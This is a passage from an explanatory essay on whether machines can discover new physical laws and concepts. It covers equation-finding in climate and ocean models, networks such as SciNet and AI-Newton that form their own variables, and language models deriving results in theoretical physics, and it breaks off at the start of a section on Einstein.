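Two years later, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, put the equation into ICON and compared twenty simulated years with observations. At first the model's balance of incoming and outgoing radiation was badly off, so they used an automatic procedure to adjust 24 of its parameters. They gave the old version of ICON the same kind of tuning to make the comparison fair. The new equation reduced the error in cloud cover by 15 percent worldwide and by 76 percent over the Southern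 Ocean, though it worsened an existing excess of cloud over Canada and Greenland. The tuning targeted global quantities, so the large improvement over one ocean is evidence that the equation captures something about clouds. Of the cases here, this comes closest to a confirmed prediction. They also ran the model with the sea surface 4 degrees warmer and got plausible changes in cloud, but nobody can check those against observations yet.

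An equation for ocean eddies is better connected to theory. Eddies are swirls of water roughly 10 to 100 km across, too small for most climate models to simulate. In 2020 Laure Zanna and Thomas Bolton smoothed a detailed ocean simulation onto a coarse grid and looked for an equation for the effect of the eddies this removed. According to *Machine Learning Workflows in Climate Modeling* (2025), they used sparse regression, the same general approach as SINDy, with candidate terms built from the currents, the temperature and how both vary from place to place.

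Their equation closely resembles ones that oceanographers had already derived from physical arguments, which makes it more trustworthy but less original. It improved the average currents when the team ran it in an ocean model, and *A stable implementation of a data-driven scale-aware mesoscale parameterization* (2023) developed it further. A later team found a more accurate equation, but Grundner and colleagues point out that people helped choose its terms, and that it depends on fine spatial detail that a climate model may not be able to calculate.

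### New effective laws, or normal science?

These cases can be read as showing that machines have found new effective laws, which would refute half of the 2009 letter. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. It puts the dark-matter formula in the second category, along with Kepler's laws. By the standard of Anderson's "More Is Different", a correct law for dust in a plasma would be real physics even though every particle obeys electrodynamics.

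On the other reading, the machines filled gaps in frameworks that people had already established. The dusty-plasma model assumed Newton's second law, the dark-matter simulation used known gravity, and the cloud and ocean simulations used known fluid mechanics. *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), a review, says that discovering equations for turbulence and similar problems is valuable because it supplies missing terms, "not because it replaces established physical laws". In Shalyt and colleagues' table, the third category has a question mark in place of AI examples.

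The second reading describes the work more accurately, but it doesn't rescue the letter, because by Kuhn's account Coulomb's law was normal science too.

None of these relations is as secure as Coulomb's law, which is a different problem for the first reading. The dark-matter formula passed a test outside its range, but only in a simulation. The cloud equation improved a climate model after people adjusted its constants. These relations are promising candidates for effective laws, and more testing could show whether they qualify, without any new idea about how machines discover things.

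The dusty-plasma result may matter most, even though it produced no formula. If other laboratories confirm the dust charges, physicists will have an anomaly that the obvious correction makes worse. The most likely outcome is a better theory of how dust collects charge, which would not be a revolution.

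## Machines that form their own concepts

People supply the variables that equation-finding programs work with, but scientific revolutions often change what those variables are. A machine that started a revolution would probably need to form its own concepts, which is close to the second of Kaiser and colleagues' three conditions.

Victorian cholera records show how much a machine's conclusions can depend on which variables people recorded. Doctors at the time blamed disease on bad air, and the physician William Farr compared death rates in London's 1849 outbreak with the height of each district above the Thames. Deaths fell sharply with height, and he attributed this to bad air gathering on low ground. The pattern was real, but the low districts were also closest to the contaminated river. According to Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an AI trained on Farr's records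 could have predicted which neighborhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest, but it could not have arrived at the idea of a microorganism that lives in water, because nobody had recorded such a variable.

Farr's records lacked both the source of each household's water and the microorganism that causes cholera, and the water source was much easier to add. In the 1850s John Snow compared households by water company and found far more cholera deaths among those supplied from a polluted stretch of the Thames than among neighbors whose water came from further upstream. Snow added a column to the data without needing a new concept, and a program with that column could have found the same pattern. Researchers such as Robert Koch needed microscopes and culture dishes to find the microorganism.

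### Lenat's Automated Mathematician

In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician (AM), a program to invent mathematical concepts without outside data. AM started with about a hundred simple concepts, mostly about sets, and some 250 rules of thumb for varying them and judging which results were interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Once AM had the concept of a divisor, it looked at numbers with very few divisors and so found the primes, which have exactly two. It also reportedly reached Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

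The usual criticism, which Djajadikerta repeats, is that many of these concepts were already implicit in the way AM represented mathematics. Lenat came to a similar view in the 1980s. AM's concepts were short pieces of code in Lisp, a programming language closely related to mathematical functions, so a small change to the code often produced another meaningful piece of mathematics. Nobody has a similar language for theories of combustion, in which small changes usually produce another sensible theory.

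### SciNet and the view from the sun

Later systems started from measurements. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) models its machine on a physicist who watches a particle move at a steady speed. The physicist can forget the individual observations and keep two numbers, the starting position and the speed, which are enough to predict the particle's position at any later time.

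Their network, SciNet, has the same structure. An encoder turns the observations into a few numbers in a narrow middle layer. A decoder then receives those numbers and a question, such as a time, and computes an answer without access to the observations. Any information it uses from the observations must pass through the middle layer, so after training people can examine that layer to see what the network kept.

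The network received 50 simulated positions of a damped pendulum, and its middle layer could hold three numbers. After training, one number varied with the damping, another with the spring constant, which determines the frequency, and the third hardly changed. For a collision between two particles, the layer could hold only one number, which varied with their total angular momentum. These results came partly from the set-up. For the pendulum, training penalised correlations between the numbers, and the damping and spring constant varied independently in the data. Iten and colleagues say they got the textbook quantities under this assumption of independence.

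Their most famous test was about Copernicus. The data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations, spread over his lifetime, of the directions of the sun and Mars as seen from Earth. In the simulation, Earth and Mars moved in perfect circles. SciNet had to predict later directions using two numbers, and it could only add a constant to each from one week to the next.

That restriction largely determined what SciNet found. Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes stops and moves backwards against the stars, so adding the same amount to its direction every week soon gives the wrong answer. Seen from the sun, Earth's angle grows by about 6.9 degrees every week and Mars's by about 3.7. SciNet's two numbers were mixtures of these angles. Nothing required SciNet to separate them, because the sum or difference of two steadily growing angles also changes steadily.

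Iten and colleagues describe this as a switch to a heliocentric representation, which overstates the result. One of the two angles was practically in the data already, since the direction of the sun from Earth is exactly opposite to the direction of Earth from the sun. The same two angles also work in Tycho Brahe's system, where the sun circles a stationary Earth and Mars circles the sun. SciNet's representation stores the observations very compactly, but it does not distinguish Copernicus's system from Tycho's. Nothing in the middle layer corresponds to Copernicus's claim that Earth is one of the planets.

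Li, Gu and Wu (2024), in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning*, removed the restriction to adding a constant. In their version, another network learns how the middle numbers change, and the only assumption is that they follow some differential equation. With the same kind of data, two numbers gave a much lower error than one, while a third or fourth helped only slightly. Both numbers changed at a constant rate, although the method no longer required this. Li and colleagues wanted the network to learn concepts and equations together because each depends on the other. Schrödinger, for example, introduced the wave function along with the equation it obeys. Kuhn's example of Ohm's law also supports this view.

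### Counting hidden variables in video

SciNet still received angles and positions that people had chosen to measure. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data* (2021), Chen, Huang and colleagues started from video instead. One of the colleagues was Hod Lipson, whose program Eureqa had relied on people to supply the angles and angular velocities of its pendulums.

Each frame of their video has 128 × 128 pixels in three colors, or 49,152 numbers. A pendulum's state takes only two numbers, its angle and angular velocity, but a single frame does not show the velocity. The network therefore received two frames at a time and predicted the frames that followed, again through a narrow middle layer. When the researchers narrowed this layer to the true number of variables, the predictions failed, so they left it wider and measured how many dimensions its values filled.

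They did this by counting neighbors. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance around one of them finds about twice as many neighbors. On a surface it finds about four times as many, and in d dimensions about 2ᵈ times as many. Once the researchers had estimated d, they trained a second network to compress the values into d numbers.

Chen and colleagues tried this on nine systems, from pendulums to a lava lamp and flames, and called the counts highly accurate wherever they knew the answer. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) later compared their method with a newer one and got less flattering results:

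| System | True number | Method of Chen and colleagues | Newer method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 3.52 | 4.02 |
| Elastic pendulum | 6 | 4.46 | 6.00 |

Someone who did not know the correct number of variables would round 4.46 to 4 and miss two of them. Nobody knows the correct number for flames, so that count cannot be checked.

Even a correct count of variables leaves open which ones to use, because many sets describe the same motion. Chen and colleagues suggest that a pendulum's kinetic and potential energy could replace its angle and angular velocity, although the energies don't show which side the arm is on or which way it is moving. The variables from their method jumped abruptly while the pendulum swung smoothly. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) found the same problem in variables learned without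 extra constraints, and fixed it by requiring the variables to change smoothly. The requirement is sensible, but people added it because they already expected physical quantities to behave that way.

### AI-Newton

AI-Newton, a program from Peking University, stores its concepts as definitions that a person can read. Fang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Newton*, tested it on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and inclined planes, and added random errors to the measurements. The program received positions, spring lengths, times and the layout of each experiment. It then repeated four steps:

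1. Choose an experiment and a few existing concepts.
2. Search for a combination of them that stays constant or equals zero. If a law from other experiments fails here, try to repair it by adding a simple term.
3. Simplify the results and remove duplicates.
4. Save useful quantities as new concepts, and save relations that also hold in other experiments as general laws.

Velocity was an easy start, since it is the rate of change of position. The program defined a ball's mass by hanging the ball from a standard spring and recording how far the spring stretched. It could then use that number for the same ball in every other experiment.

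The program developed its concept of energy in several steps. In elastic collisions, it found that the total of ½mv² (apart from a factor of 2 in its conventions) over all the balls stays the same. This law fails when a spring is attached, because the balls slow down as the spring stretches. The program corrected the law by adding a term for the spring, ½kx², and later added terms for gravity near the ground and between celestial bodies. In up to 1,200 trials, it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws on average, including Newton's second law.

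Fang and colleagues say that the program had no prior physical knowledge. It started without mass, force or energy, but their supplement shows that people specified which kinds of object exist and which mathematical operations to use. They also supplied templates for concepts, including one for a fixed property of an object that a standard experiment measures and every other experiment can use. That template already contains half the idea of mass. The experiments involved only elastic forces and gravity, with no friction, so adding a missing term could always restore energy conservation. Real springs gradually stop bouncing, and physicists had to account for heat to preserve the law.

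AI-Newton also found a second way to define mass, from how fast a ball oscillates on a spring. The stretched spring measures gravitational mass, which determines how strongly gravity pulls on the ball, while the oscillation measures inertial mass, which determines how hard the ball is to accelerate. The program established that the two numbers were always equal and kept only one. Einstein thought this equality needed an explanation, and it became one of his starting points for general relativity. Removing duplicates helps build a compact theory, but here it removed one of the best clues that the theory was incomplete.

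### Good orbits and bad forces

AI-Newton's makers designed it to look for concepts. A more general hope is that a network trained only to predict will form the right concepts by itself, because they help it predict. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary motion.

They simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next position. The network had 109 million adjustable numbers. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Using a planet's last position as the prediction gave a mean squared error about 6,000 times larger than the transformer's.

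Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network had learned Newtonian mechanics by examining how it generalised from very few examples. They invented 100 quantities that depended only on the variables Newton would use (masses, relative positions and relative velocities). For each quantity, they trained a copy of the network on 100 examples and collected its predictions for other orbits. If the network organised orbits by Newton's variables, two orbits in nearly the same state should have received similar predictions from every copy. Often their predictions differed, and orbits in very different states received similar ones.

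Next they trained the network further to predict gravitational force. On our own solar system, with 1 percent of the true forces as examples, it did poorly. They then trained it on thousands of other systems, took five samples of its predictions and ran symbolic regression on each. With m₁ and m₂ for the masses of the planet and its star, and r for the distance between them, the results were:

| Sample | Force proportional to |
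| --- | --- |
| True law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. As a check, Vafa and colleagues ran the same procedure on a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, and the procedure produced Newton's law for all five samples.

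A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the positions do not reveal the force, which might make the task unfair. Vafa and colleagues addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, leaving only the effect of distance to work out. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses and got a force proportional to m₁/eʳ.

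They conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The five formulas show only that the network had no stable law of force. All five samples came from the same trained network, and symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when the predictions follow no law, so the formulas are probably not five rules that the network was using.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions in five solar systems and a few force values, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the results were poor. The test was small and the models date from 2025, so it doesn't show how current models would perform.

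### Kepler or Newton

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, asked what such a network would need in order to learn Newton's mechanics. They found three things:

1. **Smooth space.** Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and to the network, neighboring bins were at first as unrelated as two random words. Even after training it had only a rough map of space, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers.
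2. **Stability.** With ordinary numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random errors to the positions during training made the network much more robust.
3. **A short memory.** They varied how many past positions the network could use.

The third change decided which physics the network learned. To see what it had learned, the researchers checked how well a simple linear formula could read a given quantity off the network's internal values. The R² figures were:

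| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network fits an ellipse and continues it, as Kepler might have done. With two, the easiest way to predict the next position is roughly

next = 2 × current − previous − (Δt)² × GM × current/r³

where the positions are measured from the sun, Δt is the time between them, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the pull of the sun. A network that predicts well this way has to calculate that pull.

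General-purpose networks can therefore learn Newtonian force, but this one had considerable human help. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two positions because they knew that Newton's law needs only two. Every simulated planet also orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network never had to learn how force depends on mass. Accuracy alone would have favored the long-memory network, which learned Kepler's description instead of Newton's, because an ellipse fitted to many positions is less sensitive to errors.

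Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue instead that the original test destroyed what it was meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the trained network unchanged and used a linear formula to read the force from its internal values. On new solar systems, this estimate had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After they retrained the whole network to predict force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation was 0.05. The retraining had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance.

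Internò and colleagues blame the narrow retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our solar system, which has only one star. It fits the five strange formulas less well, because those came from a larger test with stars ranging from half to five times the sun's mass.

Their own recovery of Newton's law is also only partial. The formula they extracted adds 1/r² to a leftover term, whereas the true law multiplies 1/r² by the two masses. A correlation of 0.91 means the reading accounts for about 83 percent of the variation in force, not far from the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues found for long memories. Both studies suggest that networks trained on orbits contain approximate information about force. Vafa and colleagues had already explained that they wanted more than this because a reading can find information that a network does not use on a new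 task.

### From a variable to a concept

All these interpretations depended on people who already had the concept. Liu and colleagues could look for force inside their network because Newton had defined it, and they list this as a limitation. The same method would miss an equally useful quantity in a network if no physicist had thought of it.

A compressed variable is a number that summarises one set of data well enough to predict more of the same. A scientific concept must also apply to other kinds of systems, as mass does to pendulums, collisions and planets. SciNet's number for damping helps predict the pendulums it was trained on, but a new network trained on collisions has to learn its own variables from scratch. AI-Newton comes closest to forming a scientific concept, because it measures mass in one experiment and uses it in others, but physicists already had the concept of mass.

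Scientists must also be able to argue about a concept. Shalyt and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Mario Bunge, who wrote that a theory relating only inputs to outputs lacks "conceptual handles" that anyone could question or prove wrong. When such a predictor fails, people can retrain it, but they have no particular belief to give up. AI-Newton's definition of mass can be challenged, because someone could find a ball for which the two ways of measuring mass disagree.

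Genetics shows how a variable can become a concept. Djajadikerta argues that an AI trained on breeders' records would learn to predict the size and color of offspring but would never discover the gene, which seems too strong. Gregor Mendel crossed round-seeded peas with wrinkled-seeded ones and counted about three round seeds for every wrinkled one in the second generation. He concluded that each plant carries two hidden factors, one from each parent. A network with a narrow middle layer might well find in such data a variable with three values, for plants with two round factors, two wrinkled factors or one of each.

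At that stage the variable would only summarise counts of peas. In the early twentieth century biologists placed Mendel's factors, now called genes, on chromosomes and found that those close together on the same chromosome tend to be inherited together. They could then use breeding experiments to map the order of genes in fruit flies, which nobody could have done with a variable that only predicted the shape of peas.

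## Language models in theoretical physics

SciNet and AI-Newton had to build their concepts from measurements. A language model starts with concepts that physicists have already put into words and equations, because its training text includes much of the physics literature. Since early 2026, physicists have used these models to derive new results from existing theories. In most cases a person chose the problem, and often the approach as well, so it takes some work to determine how much the model contributed.

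### GPT-5.2 and the gluon formula

Gluons carry the strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists predict what happens when gluons collide by calculating a scattering amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. Each gluon has a helicity, plus or minus, depending on whether its spin points along or against its direction of motion. Physicists often presumed that the amplitude is zero at tree level, the first approximation, when one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus.

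The usual argument that the amplitude is zero starts with the polarization vectors, one for each of the n gluons. Physicists have some freedom in how they write these vectors, and can choose to make them all perpendicular to one another. The amplitude is then zero unless every vector can pair with a momentum, and there are at most n − 2 momenta for the n vectors. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, point out a gap in this argument. Making the vectors perpendicular requires dividing by certain quantities that depend on the gluons' momenta, so it fails when those quantities are zero. The amplitude can then be nonzero, though only for complex momenta or in a mathematical space-time with two dimensions of time. Such collisions can't be observed, but theorists often calculate in these settings to learn about the structure of a theory.

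The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons. Each is a combination of signs. For four gluons it is

A = ½(s₂,₃ s₄,₁ + s₁,₂ s₃,₄)

where each s is +1 or −1, depending on the momenta of the gluons in the subscript. For six gluons there are already 32 terms. In the special case where the minus gluon comes in and the plus gluons go out, GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from OpenAI, found a much shorter form. For six gluons it is

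A = ½(s₁,₂ + s₂,₃) × ½(s₁,₂₃ + s₃,₄) × ½(s₁,₂₃₄ + s₄,₅) × ½(s₁,₂₃₄₅ + s₅,₆)

where s₁,₂₃ compares gluon 1 with gluons 2 and 3 taken together. Each factor is 1, −1 or 0, so the whole amplitude is too. Every further gluon adds one more factor, and the model conjectured that this pattern continues for any number of gluons.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), an internal version of the model then spent roughly 12 hours arriving at the same formula and proving it. Guevara and colleagues checked the result by hand with a standard method that builds large amplitudes from smaller ones. They also checked it against the requirement that, as one gluon's energy falls to zero, the amplitude reduces in a known way to the amplitude for one gluon fewer.

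The conjecture resembles Balmer's formula for hydrogen, which also came from four known cases. But Balmer had no theory behind his formula, whereas the gluon formula follows from a theory that physicists had used for decades, so a proof could settle it at once and it is not a new physical law. Physicists did give up a mistaken belief about their theory, but people, rather than the language model, set out to show that it was mistaken.

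Anthropic (2026), a competitor of OpenAI, similarly thought the paper would have been interesting even without the short formula, because the main result is that the amplitude isn't zero. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, one of the physicists, had been stuck on the problem. He told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that for a moment he felt like he "was working with a creative person", and added that this was "all psychological".

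*Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) builds on the simplification by extending the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles that carry gravity. Parts of one five-particle amplitude expand into 44 terms, but in a special region the whole amplitude is a product of three factors.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured in *TheoPhysEval* how well language models do the ordinary calculations of theoretical physics. They asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and unpublished. The 50 problems they collected come from eleven areas, including fluid flow, biological physics and black holes. A typical problem would take a world expert in its area about a day or less.

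Many contributors wrote problems by changing a calculation from one of their own papers. One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly the time at which information starts to come out of it. A published paper gives the Page time for a certain arrangement in five dimensions, and the problem is to find it in four. A solver has to find the paper, adapt its equations and solve them numerically, taking care where they break down. This work took one of the paper's authors about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

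Each model could write and run programs. It attempted the problems once with web search and once without, and nobody gave it hints:

| Model | Correct with web search | Correct without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

GPT-6 Astra's 50 attempts with web search cost $116, or about $2.30 each. With only one run per model, a difference of two or three problems between models means little. Removing web search made little difference, although many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of that literature.

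Astra's score was lower at first. According to Kagan-Kans (2026), in the Understanding AI newsletter article *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, the team gave Astra the official solutions to the problems it had missed and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra answered that the mistakes were in the official solutions. The contributors checked, found subtle errors in their own work and corrected them, after which Astra's answers matched. This also counts against the possibility that the high score came from leaked answers, since a model repeating them would have repeated the errors too. Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak because some contributors had used AI tools to solve their problems.

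Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who wrote one of the faulty solutions, now gives Astra one of his old papers every day. "Pretty much every paper that I send it, it has something to say," he told Kagan-Kans. Such checking could also help physicists rule out faulty calculations much sooner, like the one behind the anomaly in the moon's perigee. They could then take the remaining anomalies more seriously.

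The one problem Astra got wrong is the one most like discovering a law. It gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that would produce it, the kind of task SINDy was built for. No model solved it. It would be easy to overinterpret this failure, because the solution depends partly on a play on words in the question, and Kagan-Kans calls the problem something of a trick question.

Chandra and colleagues deliberately left out important open problems, and they say that none of the 50 problems they included requires great originality or the ability to build a new theory. Machines can clearly contribute to normal science by doing calculations like these at the level of the best specialists, for less than the price of a lunch. The score doesn't measure whether they can produce revolutions, because every problem came with its theory and question already chosen.

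### The Yang–Mills proof

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced three results from its models, one each in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said the company had asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them. The physics result concerns quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, and "completions" of the Standard Model. The *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from the Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in California, says the physics result includes a smaller problem, the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory.

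Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, and versions of it now describe every known force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists*, on the physics blog 4gravitons (2026), explains what it means for such a theory to exist. Physicists use approximations and simulations to get predictions from it. For example, they may replace space and time with a grid of points and repeat a calculation on finer and finer grids until the answer barely changes. Nobody had proved that an exact theory, satisfying a precise list of axioms, lies behind these approximations. Mathematical physicists had proved this only for simpler theories.

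A language model at OpenAI produced the proof, and the company has said little about how. The written version is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, 2026, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*). Another version is in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Ethan Sussman and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, were also using AI on the same problem.

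OpenAI gave the proof to five physicists, led by the Nobel laureate David Gross, who made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory. A computer had already checked the logic, so they concentrated on whether the definitions in the Lean version matched the ones physicists and mathematicians use. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. They also found that the proof does not properly credit the earlier work it relies on.

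The proof covers the first part of a problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. The second part, which is still open, is to show that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero even though gluons have none.

Physicists had long taken the theory's existence for granted. Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, notes that they already knew how to calculate with it and that experiments at the largest accelerators support its predictions. According to 4gravitons, specialists saw the existence problem as too difficult and not especially urgent. The proof is a major achievement in mathematical physics, but it works entirely within the existing framework and does not change the results of calculations such as that of the proton's mass. Similarly, when nineteenth-century mathematicians gave calculus a rigorous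 foundation, the planetary orbits calculated from Newton's laws stayed the same.

The completions of the Standard Model could depart further from known physics. A completion is usually a larger theory that agrees with the original wherever people have tested the original, and still makes sense at much higher energies. It may contain particles or forces that nobody has seen. Douglas and colleagues released this material on 25 November and marked it as unassessed, so it is too early to say whether it contains new physics or only new mathematics.

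### The Standard Model on a grid

Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used GPT-6 Astra to work on a related problem. He wanted to define the whole Standard Model on a grid, as physicists already do for the strong force. The obstacle is the weak force, which treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently.

A simple example in one dimension shows why this is hard. A massless particle with momentum p should have energy E = p, in suitable units. On a grid with spacing a, the most natural calculation gives

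E = sin(pa)/a

The two agree for small momenta, but the sine returns to zero at p = π/a, where it slopes the other way, so the grid contains a second particle that moves in the opposite direction. In three dimensions, a left-handed particle similarly acquires an unwanted right-handed partner. Physicists have a method that removes the partner but leaves a phase in the equations undetermined. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), finding the right phase for the full Standard Model had been an open problem for more than 25 years.

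Craig had a strategy but could not prove that it worked in every required case. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof. In OpenAI's *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*, Craig presents the result as a candidate for the missing definition. As with the gluons, a person supplied the idea and a model did much of the hardest technical work. If other physicists accept the definition, they will have a better formulation of the theory they already use.

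### Proofs, experiments and quantum gravity

Mathematics gives a language model a test of success almost as clear as the rule for winning at chess. Once people agree on the definitions, Lean can accept or reject a proof without relying on anyone's opinion, and AI has settled several famous problems in pure mathematics under such conditions. People still have work to do after a proof is accepted by Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) says that the principles behind its prizes concern both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

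A physical theory can be consistent and still be false. Newton's theory of gravity has no logical flaw, and only observation could show that Mercury does not follow it exactly. Some theories are extremely hard to test this way. A theory of quantum gravity would combine general relativity with quantum mechanics, and its distinctive effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the largest particle collider. There may be no feasible experiment for choosing between two such theories.

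In November 2026, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran produced a quantum-gravity preprint with GPT-6 Astra. Other theorists can check its derivations and whether it fits what they know about gravity, but those checks cannot show that nature works as it describes. At a few weeks old, the preprint is also too new to have changed a framework, whatever it proposes.

Where data are available, a program can do some of the testing itself. OpenAI Academy describes FERMIACC, a system for investigating odd results from particle colliders. Its agents propose models of new particles, simulate what a detector would record and compare that with the actual data. OpenAI Academy gives the example of a reading that hinted at a new particle and prompted about 500 papers before the effect disappeared. FERMIACC could save physicists much of that effort. It is well suited to finding a missing particle, as astronomers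 found Neptune, but if the fault lay in the rules of particle physics themselves, it would keep proposing particles that don't exist, like the planet Vulcan.

Theories in condensed matter physics, Anderson and Abrahams's field, are easier to test than theories of quantum gravity. A laboratory can often make a new material and measure it within months, so a model's theory of that material could be tested quickly. The lack of feasible experiments is a much bigger problem for fundamental laws than for effective ones.

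### Which questions are worth asking

Chandra and colleagues think that calculation in physics comes only after someone has constructed a theory, asked the right broad questions about it and turned those into something that can be calculated. They write that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, and that they do not seem to share physicists' "taste" in problems. When asked for new problems, agents dwell on details that a person might find dull. A good researcher who gets stuck will often find an easier problem that is just as interesting, but in their experience agents are poor at this.

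This is the judgement of experienced users, who say that they cannot quantify it and that other researchers may have had different experiences. It may also soon be out of date. Suvrat Raju, who helped to start the project, told Kagan-Kans that about six months earlier a leading model had failed the first problem he tried. By September the best models were solving about 60 percent of the project's problems, and soon afterwards Astra solved nearly all of them. Raju does not plan a second version, because the contributors had already given him the hardest problems they could. He and his colleagues think that agents might soon become excellent at independent research, though this will take more than skill at solving problems.

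Juan Maldacena, one of the field's leading theorists, told Kagan-Kans that he uses models in a more limited way, for some calculations and for searching the literature. Karch, by contrast, keeps agents running around the clock. Some of the enthusiasm comes from people with ties to OpenAI, which gives Karch a free subscription and has Craig as a visiting scientist, but anyone can check the calculations.

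Kagan-Kans suggests that AI may let physicists calculate less, at least for a while, and spend more time on concepts. People would then still choose the questions. The gluon paper suggests that this division may not last, because noticing that a long expression ought to have a short form already takes a little judgement. But people had directed the model to that expression. To show better judgement, a model would have to decide for itself to re-examine an accepted argument, such as the one for zero amplitudes.

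## Proposing new premises when the data do not demand them

In the gluon work, people decided which accepted belief to doubt. A revolution in physics can require going further and replacing a theory's basic assumptions while its predictions still look excellent. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that language models cannot do this. His is the strongest current version of the claim that machines lack a mechanism for revolutionary science. Unlike Anderson and Abrahams, he says what he thinks is missing and how engineers might supply it.

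He starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. Experience is at the bottom and a theory's axioms, its unproved starting assumptions, are at the top. Logic leads down from the axioms to statements that people can check against experience. Einstein thought that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms, and that scientists reach them by an intuitive jump.

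### Deduction, induction and abduction

Zahavy describes the jump with a scheme from the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who sorted inferences by how they connect a rule, a case and a result. Peirce's own example was a bag of beans:

| Inference | Starts from | Arrives at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. Case: these beans came from this bag. | Result: these beans are white. |
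| Induction | Case: these beans came from this bag. Result: these beans are white. | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | Rule: all the beans in this bag are white. Result: these beans are white. | Case: these beans came from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees a true conclusion. The beans in the last row might have come from somewhere else.

Zahavy's definition also allows abduction to produce a new rule instead of a case, an addition his argument depends on. Le Verrier kept Newton's rule and inferred a case, an unseen planet, and the robot Adam similarly inferred which gene encoded an enzyme. Einstein instead changed the rule. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies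 that they can do what the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani calls manipulative abduction, in which someone acts out an imagined situation and arrives at an explanation that nobody has yet put into words.

*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes this limit as still debated, because laboratories have partly confirmed hypotheses produced by systems such as Google's Co-Scientist. These results are good evidence of abduction, but a hypothesis can be new and correct without changing any rule.

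### Einstein's route, 1907 to 1915

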